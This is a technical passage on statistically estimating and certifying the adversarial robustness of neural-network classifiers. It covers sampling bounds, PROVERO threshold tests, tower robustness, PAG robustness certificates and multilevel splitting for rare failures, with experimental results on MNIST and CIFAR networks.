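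The estimate is most accurate when these calls cover as many different inputs as possible. With 100,000 nominal inputs and one perturbation each, the relative error is 10%. With 1,000 inputs and 100 perturbations each, it is 33%, because the sample then contains only about ten fragile inputs, and that number varies a lot by chance. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that one perturbation per input is often enough, provided the tester has plenty of inputs.

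The earlier comparison of their noise-trained and attack-trained CIFAR-10 networks used weak noise only. Wang and colleagues also tested strong noise, with about three times the radius, and two more networks, one trained on unmodified images and one on strong noise. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
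|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| Weak noise | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 |
| Strong noise | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| Attacked images | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 |

In the two columns with noise, the average failure probability is 100% minus the figure shown. Without noise, the network with standard training was the most accurate, but under strong noise it failed on 42.4% of images, compared with 10.1% for the network trained on strong noise. For 10,000 test images with one perturbation each, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 1.6 percentage points with δ = 0.01. That is precise enough to distinguish 57.6% from 89.9%, but not 87.9% from 88.1%.

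Such estimates also need images that the network did not see in training. Under weak noise, the attack-trained network classified 96.3% of its training images correctly but only 88.1% of test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 67.3% on training images and 40.1% on test images. For random noise, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on this gap that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the network's widest layer. For worst-case perturbations, they cite a result that suggests growth with the square root of the number of input values.

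Estimating the share of inputs above a tiny local threshold t takes far more calls than estimating the average. In the network with 1% fragile inputs, suppose t is one in a million. A fragile input usually fails within a few dozen perturbations, so the tester can classify it quickly. But each robust input needs 4.6 million clean perturbations before the tester can conclude with δ = 0.01 that its local failure probability is at most t. For 1,000 nominal inputs, this takes about 4.6 billion calls, 46,000 times as many as estimating the average. With t at one in a billion, the total is in the trillions. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, draw the same contrast between a global average, for which plain Monte Carlo works, and local failure probabilities that it may be unable to estimate.

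Researchers have often used far fewer perturbations. According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues estimated local failure probabilities from 100 perturbations per image. Even if all 100 are harmless, this shows only that the image's failure probability is below 4.5%, with δ = 0.01.

### Adaptive tests of a local threshold

More samples do not help much when an input's local failure probability p is almost exactly at the threshold t, because any small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of t. Baluta and colleagues' tool, PROVERO, therefore allows a margin η above the threshold. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it answers "yes" if p is at most t and "no" if p is greater than t + η. If p is in between, either answer is acceptable.

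PROVERO starts with coarse tests that need few samples. It checks whether p is far below t, which would justify a "yes", or far above t + η, which would justify a "no". If neither check succeeds, it halves the intervals and tests again. Once the intervals are as narrow as η, a final test distinguishes t from t + η directly. It divides δ equally among the tests, so the total chance of a wrong answer is at most δ.

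This takes far fewer samples when p is far above the threshold. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, with t = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO takes 4,246 samples, while going straight to the final test would take about 4.6 million.

PROVERO's evaluation covered 33 MNIST classifiers with roughly 3,000 to 90,000 hidden units and five well-known ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million. It used up to 100 images per network and several radii, for a total of 36,971 tests. PROVERO reached a "yes" or "no" within the time limit in more than 95% of the MNIST tests and 98% of the ImageNet tests. The limit was 10 minutes per MNIST image and about 33 minutes per ImageNet image.

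Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO used far fewer samples than a standard method with a fixed sample size:

- 27 times fewer on MNIST with t = η = 0.01;
- 687 times fewer on MNIST with t = 0.0001 and η = 0.001;
- 74 times fewer on ImageNet with t = η = 0.001.

But their standard method is wasteful, since it uses 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, six times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires for the same decision. For the setting with the largest saving, the alternatives compare as follows, with δ = 0.01:

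| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size method used for comparison | 55 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 9.2 million |
| PROVERO, median in the experiments | 83,121 |
| PROVERO's final test on its own | 19,000 |
| Exact binomial test, "yes" if there are at most four failures | 10,600 |

The adaptive steps made the typical test use more samples here. The median equals the total for a run in which no early test settles the question. The interval from 0 to t = 0.0001 is already narrower than η, so no early test can return "yes". A robust image must therefore go through all the coarse tests for a "no" before it can pass the final one. Most of the 687-fold reduction in samples comes from replacing a loose bound with one suited to small probabilities, and an exact binomial test would have reduced the number further.

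Baluta and colleagues also estimated each image's adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which it still passes with t = η = 0.001. They compared this with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, using 25 images per network. The correlation averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another, so random sampling can indicate which images are easier to attack. But for one large MNIST network, the correlation with the second attack was only 0.39.

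None of this makes it practical to verify that failures are very rare. With t = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, a "yes" only rules out local failure probabilities above 0.0011. The neighbourhood with a failure probability of one in a billion would pass, but so would one where failures are 100,000 times as common. With t = η = 10⁻⁹, PROVERO's final test alone would take about 64 billion samples.

### Tower robustness

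Mu and Lim combine threshold tests on individual images into bounds on tower robustness (TR), their measure of average correctness. TR equals 1 − R_avg when the noise is uniform and the reference label is the true label of the nominal input.

For each test image, Mu and Lim use an exact binomial test to decide whether the local failure probability p is at most a limit t. They argue that approximate intervals can exaggerate the evidence in small samples. In their example, 2 of 30 perturbations cause failures and the limit is 0.01. The approximate interval has a lower end of 0.0153, which suggests that p exceeds the limit, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.9967, which they interpret as not significant.

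But the two calculations test opposite claims. The figure of 0.9967 is the probability of seeing two or fewer failures if p is 0.01, so it shows that there is no evidence for p being *below* the limit. To test whether p is *above* the limit, as the interval does, one needs the probability of two or more failures:

$$1 - 0.99^{30} - 30\cdot 0.01\cdot 0.99^{29} \approx 0.036$$

This is below the usual 5% level, so the exact test agrees with the interval. Exact tests are still safer for rare failures, but this example does not show it.

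Let A be the share of images that pass the test. Mu and Lim derive these limits:

$$(1-t)\,\frac{A-\delta}{1+\delta} \;<\; \text{TR} \;<\; 1 - t + \frac{tA}{1-\delta}$$

If a share S of inputs have a local failure probability of at most t, the network is correct on at least (1 − t)S of all perturbed inputs, which gives the lower limit. The remaining inputs fail more than a fraction t of the time, so tower robustness is at most 1 − t(1 − S), which gives the upper limit. The terms with δ allow for wrong test results. The 1 + δ in the lower limit comes from a sign error in the derivation and should be 1 − δ, so the published limit is valid but looser than necessary. The upper limit also assumes that nearly all robust images pass their test, which no fixed sample size can ensure for images whose failure probability is just below t.

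With the default values t = δ = 0.1, the lower limit can never exceed 73.6%, and the upper limit can never fall below 90%. Suppose a network fails on exactly 1% of perturbations in every neighbourhood and all images pass. Its tower robustness is 99%, but the formulas only give a lower limit of 73.6%. Setting t and δ to 0.01 raises the highest possible lower limit to 97%, but each image then needs at least 459 perturbations. With one perturbation for each of 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality would typically bound the same network's robustness between about 97.4% and 100%. These bounds also account for the random choice of test images, which the formulas leave out when A comes from a finite test set.

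Mu and Lim computed their limits for six training methods on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' method had the highest lower limit, at over 90.6%, and training on attacked images came second, at slightly above 80%. Both figures exceed 73.6%, so they must come from smaller values of t and δ than the defaults. On MNIST, all the methods had high lower limits except standard training and a method designed to make networks easier to verify by exact proof.

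Their approach can combine sampling with proofs. If a verifier has proved that an image's neighbourhood contains no counterexamples, only the other images need sampling. Mu and Lim tried this on the network designed for proofs, but its lower limit was still among the lowest of the six.

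## Can one sample certify every robustness level at once?

The zero-failure rule settles one question that the tester chose in advance, such as whether fewer than one input in 10,000 gets a 90% confident answer that a change of 0.05 could overturn. Testers rarely know beforehand which figures to choose. If they look at the results first and then report the confidence level that came out best, the rule no longer holds, because one of many levels can pass by luck. Blohm and colleagues' solution, probably approximately global (PAG) robustness, uses a single sample to give a guarantee for every combination of confidence and distance.

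### Two numbers for each input

The tester draws nominal inputs at random and records the network's prediction confidence for each, along with the distance to the nearest counterexample according to a robustness oracle. Each input thus becomes a point in two dimensions, however many dimensions the input itself has. The method uses the prediction-change check.

Here are six imaginary inputs, in order of distance:

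| Input | Confidence | Distance to nearest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

For a required distance r and a confidence level κ, an input is a violation if its confidence is at least κ and its distance is below r. The violations fill one corner of the chart, which mathematicians call a range, written here as R(r, κ). R(0.04, 0.6) contains input 2, so the sample violates that requirement, while R(0.04, 0.8) is empty.

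A range that contains no sample points is evidence of robustness only if the sample would probably have hit a range of high probability. A set of points is an ε-net if it has at least one point in every range with probability ε or more, so any range that an ε-net misses has probability below ε. It is hard to show that a random sample is probably an ε-net because there are infinitely many ranges.

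### Why a finite sample is enough

The solution relies on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of ranges is. It is the largest number of points that the ranges can separate in every possible way. Here it is at least two, because the ranges can separate inputs 1 and 2 in all four ways. Of these two inputs, R(0.02, 0.5) contains only input 1, R(0.04, 0.6) only input 2, R(0.04, 0.5) both, and R(0.01, 0.5) neither.

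No set of three points can be shattered. Any range that contains both the least confident point and the point farthest from a counterexample must also contain the third, which is at least as confident as the first and no farther from a counterexample than the second. If one point is both the least confident and the farthest, any range that contains it contains all three. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

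Blohm and colleagues then adapt a standard proof that compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size n:

1. Suppose the first sample misses a range with a probability of at least ε. The second sample should then have about εn points in that range, and it almost certainly has at least half that many.
2. Pool the 2n points and deal them into two halves at random. If at least εn/2 of them lie in the range, the chance that all of these land in the second half is at most 2 to the power −εn/2.
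3. With a VC dimension of 2, the ranges can divide the pool in at most (2n)² different ways, so it is enough to multiply by this number.

The chance that the sample is not an ε-net is therefore at most

$$\frac{(2n)^2\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}}{1-e^{-\varepsilon n/8}}$$

where the denominator accounts for the "almost certainly" in the first step. For ε = 0.0001 and n = 989,534, the pool can be divided in at most 3.9 trillion ways, each with a chance of about 1.3 in a quadrillion, which gives 0.005. That is half of δ = 0.01. The other half is for a second source of error, described below.

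A single level fixed in advance needs about 46,000 inputs, so covering all levels together costs roughly twenty times as many. Much of this comes from the generality of the proof. At any one confidence level, the ranges for different distances are nested, so the zero-failure rule covers all distances at once. A tester could fix 100 confidence levels in advance and divide the 0.005 among them, which requires

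$$n = \frac{\ln(100/0.005)}{0.0001} \approx 99{,}000$$

An input whose confidence falls between two levels would get the certified distance of the lower one. This covers every confidence level with a tenth of the sample, though slightly less precisely.

The formula does not include the network's size, its architecture or the number of input values. Blohm and colleagues emphasise that this makes the method feasible for large models, although each call to the oracle still takes longer on a larger network. The sample size depends on how many numbers describe each input. A third number with its own threshold would raise the VC dimension to 3 and the sample to about 1.44 million. If the ranges were half-spaces in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST pixels, the VC dimension would be 785 and the same formula would require about 470 million images.

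### The share of confident inputs

An ε-net bounds the probability that an input is both confident and fragile. Users are more likely to ask what share of the confident inputs are fragile, which is this probability divided by the probability of being confident. At a confidence level that no input reaches, every range is empty, so the guarantee holds trivially. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that proves global robustness for networks with up to 500 hidden units, and warns that proofs can have the same problem.

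PAG robustness avoids it by setting a minimum share of confident inputs, p_min, and certifying only confidence levels that enough sampled inputs reach. Suppose p_min is 0.01 and the sample has 989,534 inputs. If exactly 1% of all inputs reach a given level, about 9,900 sampled inputs would be expected to reach it. The method requires about 13,100 to allow for chance. The highest level that this many sampled inputs reach is the maximum certified confidence, κ_max.

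The theorem requires an independent sample from the input distribution, large enough for the chosen ε and δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every distance r and every κ up to κ_max. If no sampled input lies in R(r, κ),

$$\Pr\big[\text{distance}(x) < r \;\big|\; \text{confidence}(x)\ge\kappa\big] < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the limit is 1%, which is high enough to hold even at the least common confidence level covered. At a level that half of all inputs reach, the same empty range limits the share of fragile inputs to 0.02%. If the sample comes from a substitute distribution, the total-variation correction described earlier raises the limit.

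### A staircase of certified distances

For each confidence level, the certified distance is the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that are at least that confident. To find it for all levels, the tester goes through the sample in order of distance and keeps each input that is more confident than all those before it. Of the six inputs in the example, this keeps 1, 2, 3 and 6 and gives a staircase with four steps:

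| Confidence level | Certified distance |
|---|---|
| up to 0.55 | 0.01 |
| above 0.55, up to 0.70 | 0.03 |
| above 0.70, up to 0.90 | 0.05 |
| above 0.90, up to 0.97 | 0.09 |

Six inputs are too few to certify much, but with 989,534 inputs, the third step would mean that fewer than 1% of inputs with at least 90% confidence have a counterexample closer than 0.05. One fragile input can lower a whole step. Without input 1, the certified distance for all levels up to 0.55 would be 0.03 instead of 0.01.

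A tester can also use a new input's confidence to look up its certified distance. The chance that a random input is less robust than the staircase indicates is below ε times the number of steps, because one range per step covers the whole area under the staircase. The largest staircase in the experiments with ε = 0.0001 had 60 steps, which gives a bound of 0.6%. Rounding the distances down merges some steps, which lowers the bound.

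The probability in this result is an average over all inputs, although Blohm and colleagues describe the result as a high-probability lower bound for each point in the input space. If one input in 20,000 has a confidence between 0.80 and 0.81, all such inputs could be fragile and a certificate with ε = 0.0001 would still hold.

The staircase also applies only to nominal inputs. An attacker who has already altered an image may have raised its confidence, so looking up that confidence proves nothing. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, handle this case with only 200 to 500 unlabelled images, but for a single radius. They first run a robustness certificate on these images, using about 2,000 network calls per image. They then choose a confidence threshold that uncertified images rarely pass once random noise is added. At test time, they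 check whether one noisy copy of each incoming image passes the threshold.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, this test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the more compute-intensive certificate, and its measured error was 2.3%. The test guarantees that at most 5% of inputs pass even though an attacker has changed the network's answer on them. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration images, so the rate can exceed 5% for an unlucky set, whereas PAG robustness limits the chance of an unlucky sample to δ.

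### Experiments on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four types on MNIST or CIFAR-10, five with standard training and five with TRADES, the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues. One oracle was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps towards a wrong answer. The other was auto_LiRPA, a formal tool that calculates a distance within which the answer provably cannot change. Because auto_LiRPA is much slower, its runs used ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, which reduces the sample to 31,635 images and loosens the limit to 5%.

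After each run, they compared the staircase with 10,000 test images. A run was consistent with the guarantee if the share of fragile test images stayed within the limit of 1% or 5% at every confidence level, and the number of images below the staircase stayed within the limit for the whole staircase.

| Network (parameters) | Oracle | Training | Consistent runs | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
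| FeedForward, MNIST (39,000) | auto_LiRPA | standard | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| | | TRADES | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| | PGD | standard | 25 of 25 | 0.2 |
| | | TRADES | 19 of 25 | 0.3 |
| ConvBig, MNIST (1.7 million) | auto_LiRPA | standard | 15 of 15 | 245 |
| | | TRADES | 13 of 15 | 246 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 (272,000) | PGD | standard | 17 of 25 | 4.5 |
| | | TRADES | 25 of 25 | 133 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 (9.5 million) | PGD | standard | 25 of 25 | 39 |
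| | | TRADES | 22 of 25 | 308 |

All runs used one desktop computer with a single graphics card. PGD took 30 times as long on the robust ResNet20 networks as on the standard ones, probably because it stops at the first counterexample and so searches for longer on robust networks.

Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the FeedForward failures to the single data split mentioned earlier, and they report a similar pattern for ResNet20. They consider the failure rate in the remaining groups, 5 of 180 runs (2.8%), close to δ = 1%, but that rate excludes the two groups with the most failures.

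Chance can hardly explain the larger breaches. If the sampled and test images came from the same distribution, a new image would be no more likely to fall below the staircase than a randomly chosen sampled image is to form one of its steps. For the standard ResNet20 networks, the staircase had three steps and was built from 989,534 sampled images, so on average only 0.03 of the 10,000 test images should fall below it. In the worst run, eight test images did. For ConvBig with TRADES, about one test image should fall below the staircase, but 44 did in the worst run.

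The way the samples were made may explain this. For CIFAR-10, all 989,534 images were noisy copies of 10,000 held-out originals, about 100 copies of each, so they added no new kinds of image. If the tester used only the 10,000 originals as the sample, the theorem would support an ε of no less than about 0.7%. With p_min = 0.01, the limit would then be 72%, which is almost useless, but for confidence levels that at least half of the inputs reach, it would be a more useful 1.4%.

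### What does the oracle's answer mean?

The theorem holds for any oracle, but the meaning of the certificate depends on the oracle used. Attacks can overstate the distance to the nearest counterexample, whereas sound verifiers give a lower bound on it, as Baluta and colleagues point out.

With a verifier, every input that has a counterexample closer than r has a reported distance below r. So if fewer than 1% of confident inputs have a reported distance below r, fewer than 1% can have a counterexample that close. This reasoning fails with an attack, which may report a distance of 0.05 for an input whose true distance is 0.03. The certificate then bounds only the share of inputs on which that attack finds a counterexample within r. The check on test images cannot reveal the difference, because it uses the same attack.

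Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested how close a strong gradient-based attack comes to finding the nearest counterexample. They used a formal verifier to find the nearest counterexamples for ten MNIST digits on a network with 72 hidden neurons. In the ℓ∞ norm, these were on average about 12% closer than the ones the attack had found, and in many cases 30% to 40% closer. The attack had settled on local optima, and starting it from random points nearby did not help much. When it did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image. Such errors can hide the fragile inputs that should set the steps of the staircase.

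The choice of software also matters. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with the same limit on network calls for each. It measured each implementation against the smallest distance that any of them found for the same image. Very few consistently came close to that distance, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. The study also found five bugs in the code of some attacks. Two testers who both report a PAG certificate "with PGD" may therefore have certified different things.

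Some networks also resist known attacks without being robust. Carlini and colleagues note that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018 turned out to be vulnerable to new attacks. Such a network could have received an excellent certificate based on one of the older attacks.

Formal oracles avoid this risk but take far longer. On the standard FeedForward networks, auto_LiRPA took over a thousand times as long per image as PGD. With the larger sample of 989,534 images, a run would take about 4 hours for FeedForward and 5 days for ConvBig. The tool may also report distances much shorter than the true ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared proven lower bounds with exact distances and found a significant gap in every case it examined. A low staircase from a formal oracle may therefore mean that the network is fragile or only that the bounds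 are loose.

An exact oracle would remove the ambiguity. Blohm and colleagues tried Marabou, an exact verifier, on small MNIST networks but found it too slow for repeated runs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, found that exact verification needed too much computation to give dependable distances for CIFAR-10 networks. A practical compromise is to run an attack and a formal tool on the same sample. The staircase for the true distances must then lie between the two results, so a narrow gap would show that both oracles are close to the true distances.

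### How rare a failure can the certificate exclude?

Because the oracle searches each neighbourhood, it can find counterexamples that random perturbations would almost never hit. But the nominal inputs are still sampled at random, so the method can miss a weakness that affects only very rare inputs.

The sample size grows slightly faster than 1/ε. With ε at one in a million, the formula requires about 127 million inputs, which would take four weeks at the speed of the robust VGG11 runs. With p_min = 0.01, the certificate would limit fragile inputs to one in 10,000 confident ones. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 15 billion inputs and nine years.

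Fitting a curve to the measured distances and extrapolating would require far fewer samples. Bosman and colleagues found that the distances for 11 of 12 standard MNIST networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But for most networks trained to resist attacks, the distances did not follow this distribution. Even where the curve fits most inputs, it may be badly wrong about the most fragile one in a million, and checking this would again require millions of samples.

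## How does multilevel splitting reach very rare failures?

Plain Monte Carlo needs so many samples for rare failures because it only counts violations. It doesn't use the margin of the harmless samples, although a sample with a margin of −0.5 is much closer to a violation than one with a margin of −6. Multilevel splitting uses these margins to approach the failures in stages. Physicists developed it in the 1950s to study particle transmission, and engineers who estimate how often structures fail call it subset simulation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks.

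### A tiny probability as a product of larger ones

Let s be the margin of a random perturbation, and choose a rising series of levels L₁, L₂, … that ends at L_K = 0. A margin of zero or more has also passed every lower level, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s \ge L_k \;\big|\; s \ge L_{k-1}\big], \qquad L_0 = -\infty$$

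Nine factors of 0.1 make one in a billion, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1. In the earlier example of a neighbourhood whose margins follow a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 1, the levels are:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −4.72 | −3.67 | −2.91 | −2.28 | −1.74 | −1.25 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.002 | 0 |

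A tenth of all perturbations reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on up to the ninth. About 98.7% of the perturbations above the ninth level reach zero, so the fraction of all perturbations that reach zero is about 0.1⁹ × 0.987, or 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The hard part of multilevel splitting is drawing samples that have already passed a level. The method does this by copying the samples that have passed and moving the copies around. Drawing perturbations at random and discarding those that fall short would be as slow as plain Monte Carlo, because only one in 100,000 reaches the fifth level.

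### The algorithm, step by step

The tester chooses the number of samples N, the fraction ρ to keep at each level, the number of moves M per copy, and a minimum probability P_min. The running estimate starts at 1. Webb and colleagues' version then works as follows:

1. Draw N random perturbations from the neighbourhood.
2. Compute their margins and sort them from highest to lowest. The margin at position ρN becomes the next level, unless it is above zero, in which case the level is zero.
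3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above the level. This share is normally ρ, except at the last level.
4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and report zero.
5. Discard the samples below the level, and draw N copies at random from the rest.
6. Give each copy M small random moves that keep it at or above the level.
7. If the level is zero, stop and report the running estimate. All the samples are now counterexamples. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

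With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, each of the best 1,000 samples is copied ten times on average. Identical copies would add no information, so step 6 has to spread them over the whole region above the level. It does this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). For uniform perturbations, the algorithm proposes a random point near the current one and moves there if the point lies in the neighbourhood and its margin is at least the current level. Otherwise, it stays at the current point.

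In the toy classifier, the margin near the nominal input (0.6, 0.5) is x₂ − x₁. Suppose the level is −0.02 and a copy is at (0.54, 0.53), where the margin is −0.01. A proposal of (0.53, 0.55) has a margin of +0.02, so the copy moves. A proposal of (0.56, 0.52) has a margin of −0.04, so the copy stays.

A move between two permitted points is equally likely in either direction, so samples spread evenly over the permitted region stay evenly spread. The moves therefore do not distort the estimate. If some perturbations are more probable than others, the rule also compares the two points' probabilities and sometimes rejects a move to the less probable one.

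Small moves usually succeed but leave each copy close to its original, while large moves mostly fail. Webb and colleagues aim for a success rate of 23.4%. After each round of M moves, they halve the step size for any copy whose moves succeeded less often than this and raise it by 2% for any whose moves succeeded more often. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), an introduction for engineers, recommends a rate of 30% to 50% for a related scheme.

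The algorithm depends only on the order of the margins, so multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes its prediction confidence but does not affect the result.

### Accuracy and cost

Suppose that the moves worked perfectly, so that every level started with N fresh, independent samples. The estimate of each factor would then have a relative variance of (1 − ρ)/(ρN), and for small errors these variances add up:

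$$\text{relative variance} \approx \frac{K(1-\rho)}{\rho N}$$

In the example, the tenth factor is close enough to 1 to add almost nothing to the variance, so K is effectively 9 and the relative variance is 81/N. With N = 10,000, the relative error is 9%. The formula assumes fixed levels, but the algorithm sets them from the samples. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that this does not reduce precision when N is large.

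The moves account for nearly all of the network calls, since the margin must be computed for each proposal. The total is about N × M × K. With N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and K = 10 levels, the total is 100 million calls, a thousandth of what plain Monte Carlo needs for similar accuracy. At 0.003 seconds per call, splitting would take three and a half days, while plain Monte Carlo would take almost ten years.

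Splitting's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. If the failure probability falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸, splitting needs about 18 levels, so the number of calls roughly doubles and the relative error rises from 9% to 13%. Plain Monte Carlo would need a billion times as many samples.

The fraction ρ involves a trade-off, because a small ρ means fewer levels but a less accurate estimate at each one. For a fixed accuracy, the formula implies that the number of calls is proportional to

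$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,(\ln\rho)^2}$$

The number of calls is lowest near ρ = 0.2. The usual choice of 0.1 takes only 10% more calls than the minimum, while 0.5 takes 35% more and 0.01 takes about three times as many.

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* reports a single run on a problem much like the example, with two normally distributed inputs and a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 samples per level and ρ = 0.1, the run used only 9,100 samples and estimated the probability at 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. It needed so few samples because each new one took one move instead of hundreds. The formula predicts a relative error of 30%, so this estimate, which is 58% too high, is off by about two standard deviations. With only one move between samples, neighbouring samples resemble each other, so the true error is larger than the formula predicts.

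### Tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide and is small enough for exact verification. The benchmark includes 500 properties of this network, and exact verifiers had established that 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, and compared the results with plain Monte Carlo on 10¹⁰ samples per property.

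Splitting and plain Monte Carlo both estimated zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Plain Monte Carlo also estimated zero for 8 of the other 172, while splitting found counterexamples for all 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain Monte Carlo. Where violations were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure, the two estimates agreed closely. For the 8 properties it missed, the counterexamples prove that violations exist, but plain Monte Carlo cannot confirm splitting's probability estimates.

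They then varied the settings and compared the results for failure probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷:

- Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.
- Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 introduced a bias, mainly for the rarer failures. A larger ρ means more levels, and errors can build up from one level to the next. Reaching one in a billion takes nine levels at ρ = 0.1 but about 30 at ρ = 0.5.
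- Changing M between 100 and 1,000 mattered little at ρ = 0.1, but a lot at higher values of ρ.

A larger ρ reduces the variance for a given N in the idealised theory, but 0.1 was the better choice in practice because imperfect moves introduced bias.

Webb and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew uniform perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius and shrank the radius to make failures rarer. On MNIST, the estimates were acceptably accurate with 250 moves per copy and highly accurate with 1,000. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves for the same accuracy, so they used up to 2,000. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with 20 minutes for five billion plain samples.

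The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Memory limited N to 300, and the formula then gives a relative error of about 50% for a failure probability of one in a billion. The splitting estimates took 5 to 15 minutes each and agreed with plain Monte Carlo, which took about an hour. But the plain Monte Carlo estimates used only five million samples, so they are accurate to within 10% only for failure probabilities above one in 50,000. The experiment shows that splitting can run on a larger network, but it gives little evidence of how accurate splitting is for very rare failures.

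Splitting can also show how robustness changes during training. Webb and colleagues measured robustness around 50 MNIST images while training a convolutional network with Wong and Kolter's robust training method, which targeted perturbations of up to 0.1. The network already resisted most of these before the robust training began. Robustness improved at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data, a difference that testing at a single radius would have missed.

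### What does an estimate of zero mean?

If splitting gives a probability estimate above zero, it has found at least one counterexample. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it once. A violation then certainly exists, although the estimated probability may still be wrong.

An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence. If there are no counterexamples, the levels rise toward the highest margin in the neighbourhood without reaching zero, and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and return zero once the estimate falls below a threshold, P_min. In the training experiment, they set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes about 109 levels to reach at ρ = 0.1. An estimate below P_min cannot rise again, so stopping early does not hide a larger estimate. But the true probability may be far above P_min if the samples were unrepresentative,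 and Webb and colleagues give no bound on how often this happens.

Splitting also cannot find counterexamples with zero probability, such as the single corner in the toy classifier at a radius of 0.05. Webb and colleagues say that their method may therefore be unsuitable against a capable adversary, for whom the nearest counterexample matters more than how common counterexamples are.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

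*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, however many samples are discarded per step. The first of the proof's two assumptions is that the margins have a continuous distribution, so that ties almost never occur. A pass/fail score breaks this assumption because all passing samples tie, and the algorithm cannot rank them.

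The other assumption is that every replacement is an exact, independent draw from the region above the level. Metropolis–Hastings moves only approximate this. According to Bréhier and colleagues, the moves introduce a bias and correlations between samples that vanish only as the number of moves goes to infinity. Cérou and Guyader's formula for the variance adds a term for each level that measures how well a sample's position predicts whether it will reach failure. With perfect moves, every sample has the same chance of reaching failure, so the extra terms are zero. If the copies stay close to their originals, some have a much better chance than others, and the variance rises.

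Isolated failure regions cause a more serious problem. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed simple functions that lead the samples away from the most important failures. One of them has two normally distributed inputs, and failure occurs if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. More than 99% of failures are of the first kind. However, Breitung chose a score that at first rises much faster with the second input than with the first. Written as a margin, it is the larger of two parts:

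| Part of the margin | Formula near the centre | Formula further out |
|---|---|---|
| First input, u₁ | 0.1u₁ − 0.85, up to u₁ = 3.5 | u₁ − 4 |
| Second input, u₂ | u₂ − 2.3, up to u₂ = 2 | 0.1u₂ − 0.5 |

A sample reaches a margin of −0.3 if u₂ is at least 2, which has a probability of 2.3%, or if u₁ is at least 3.7, which has a probability of 0.011%. Only about one in 200 of the samples at this level therefore has the high u₁ that leads to the more common kind of failure. In a run with 500 samples, that is two or three, and the next round of discarding can easily remove them all. The run will then estimate a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, when the true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

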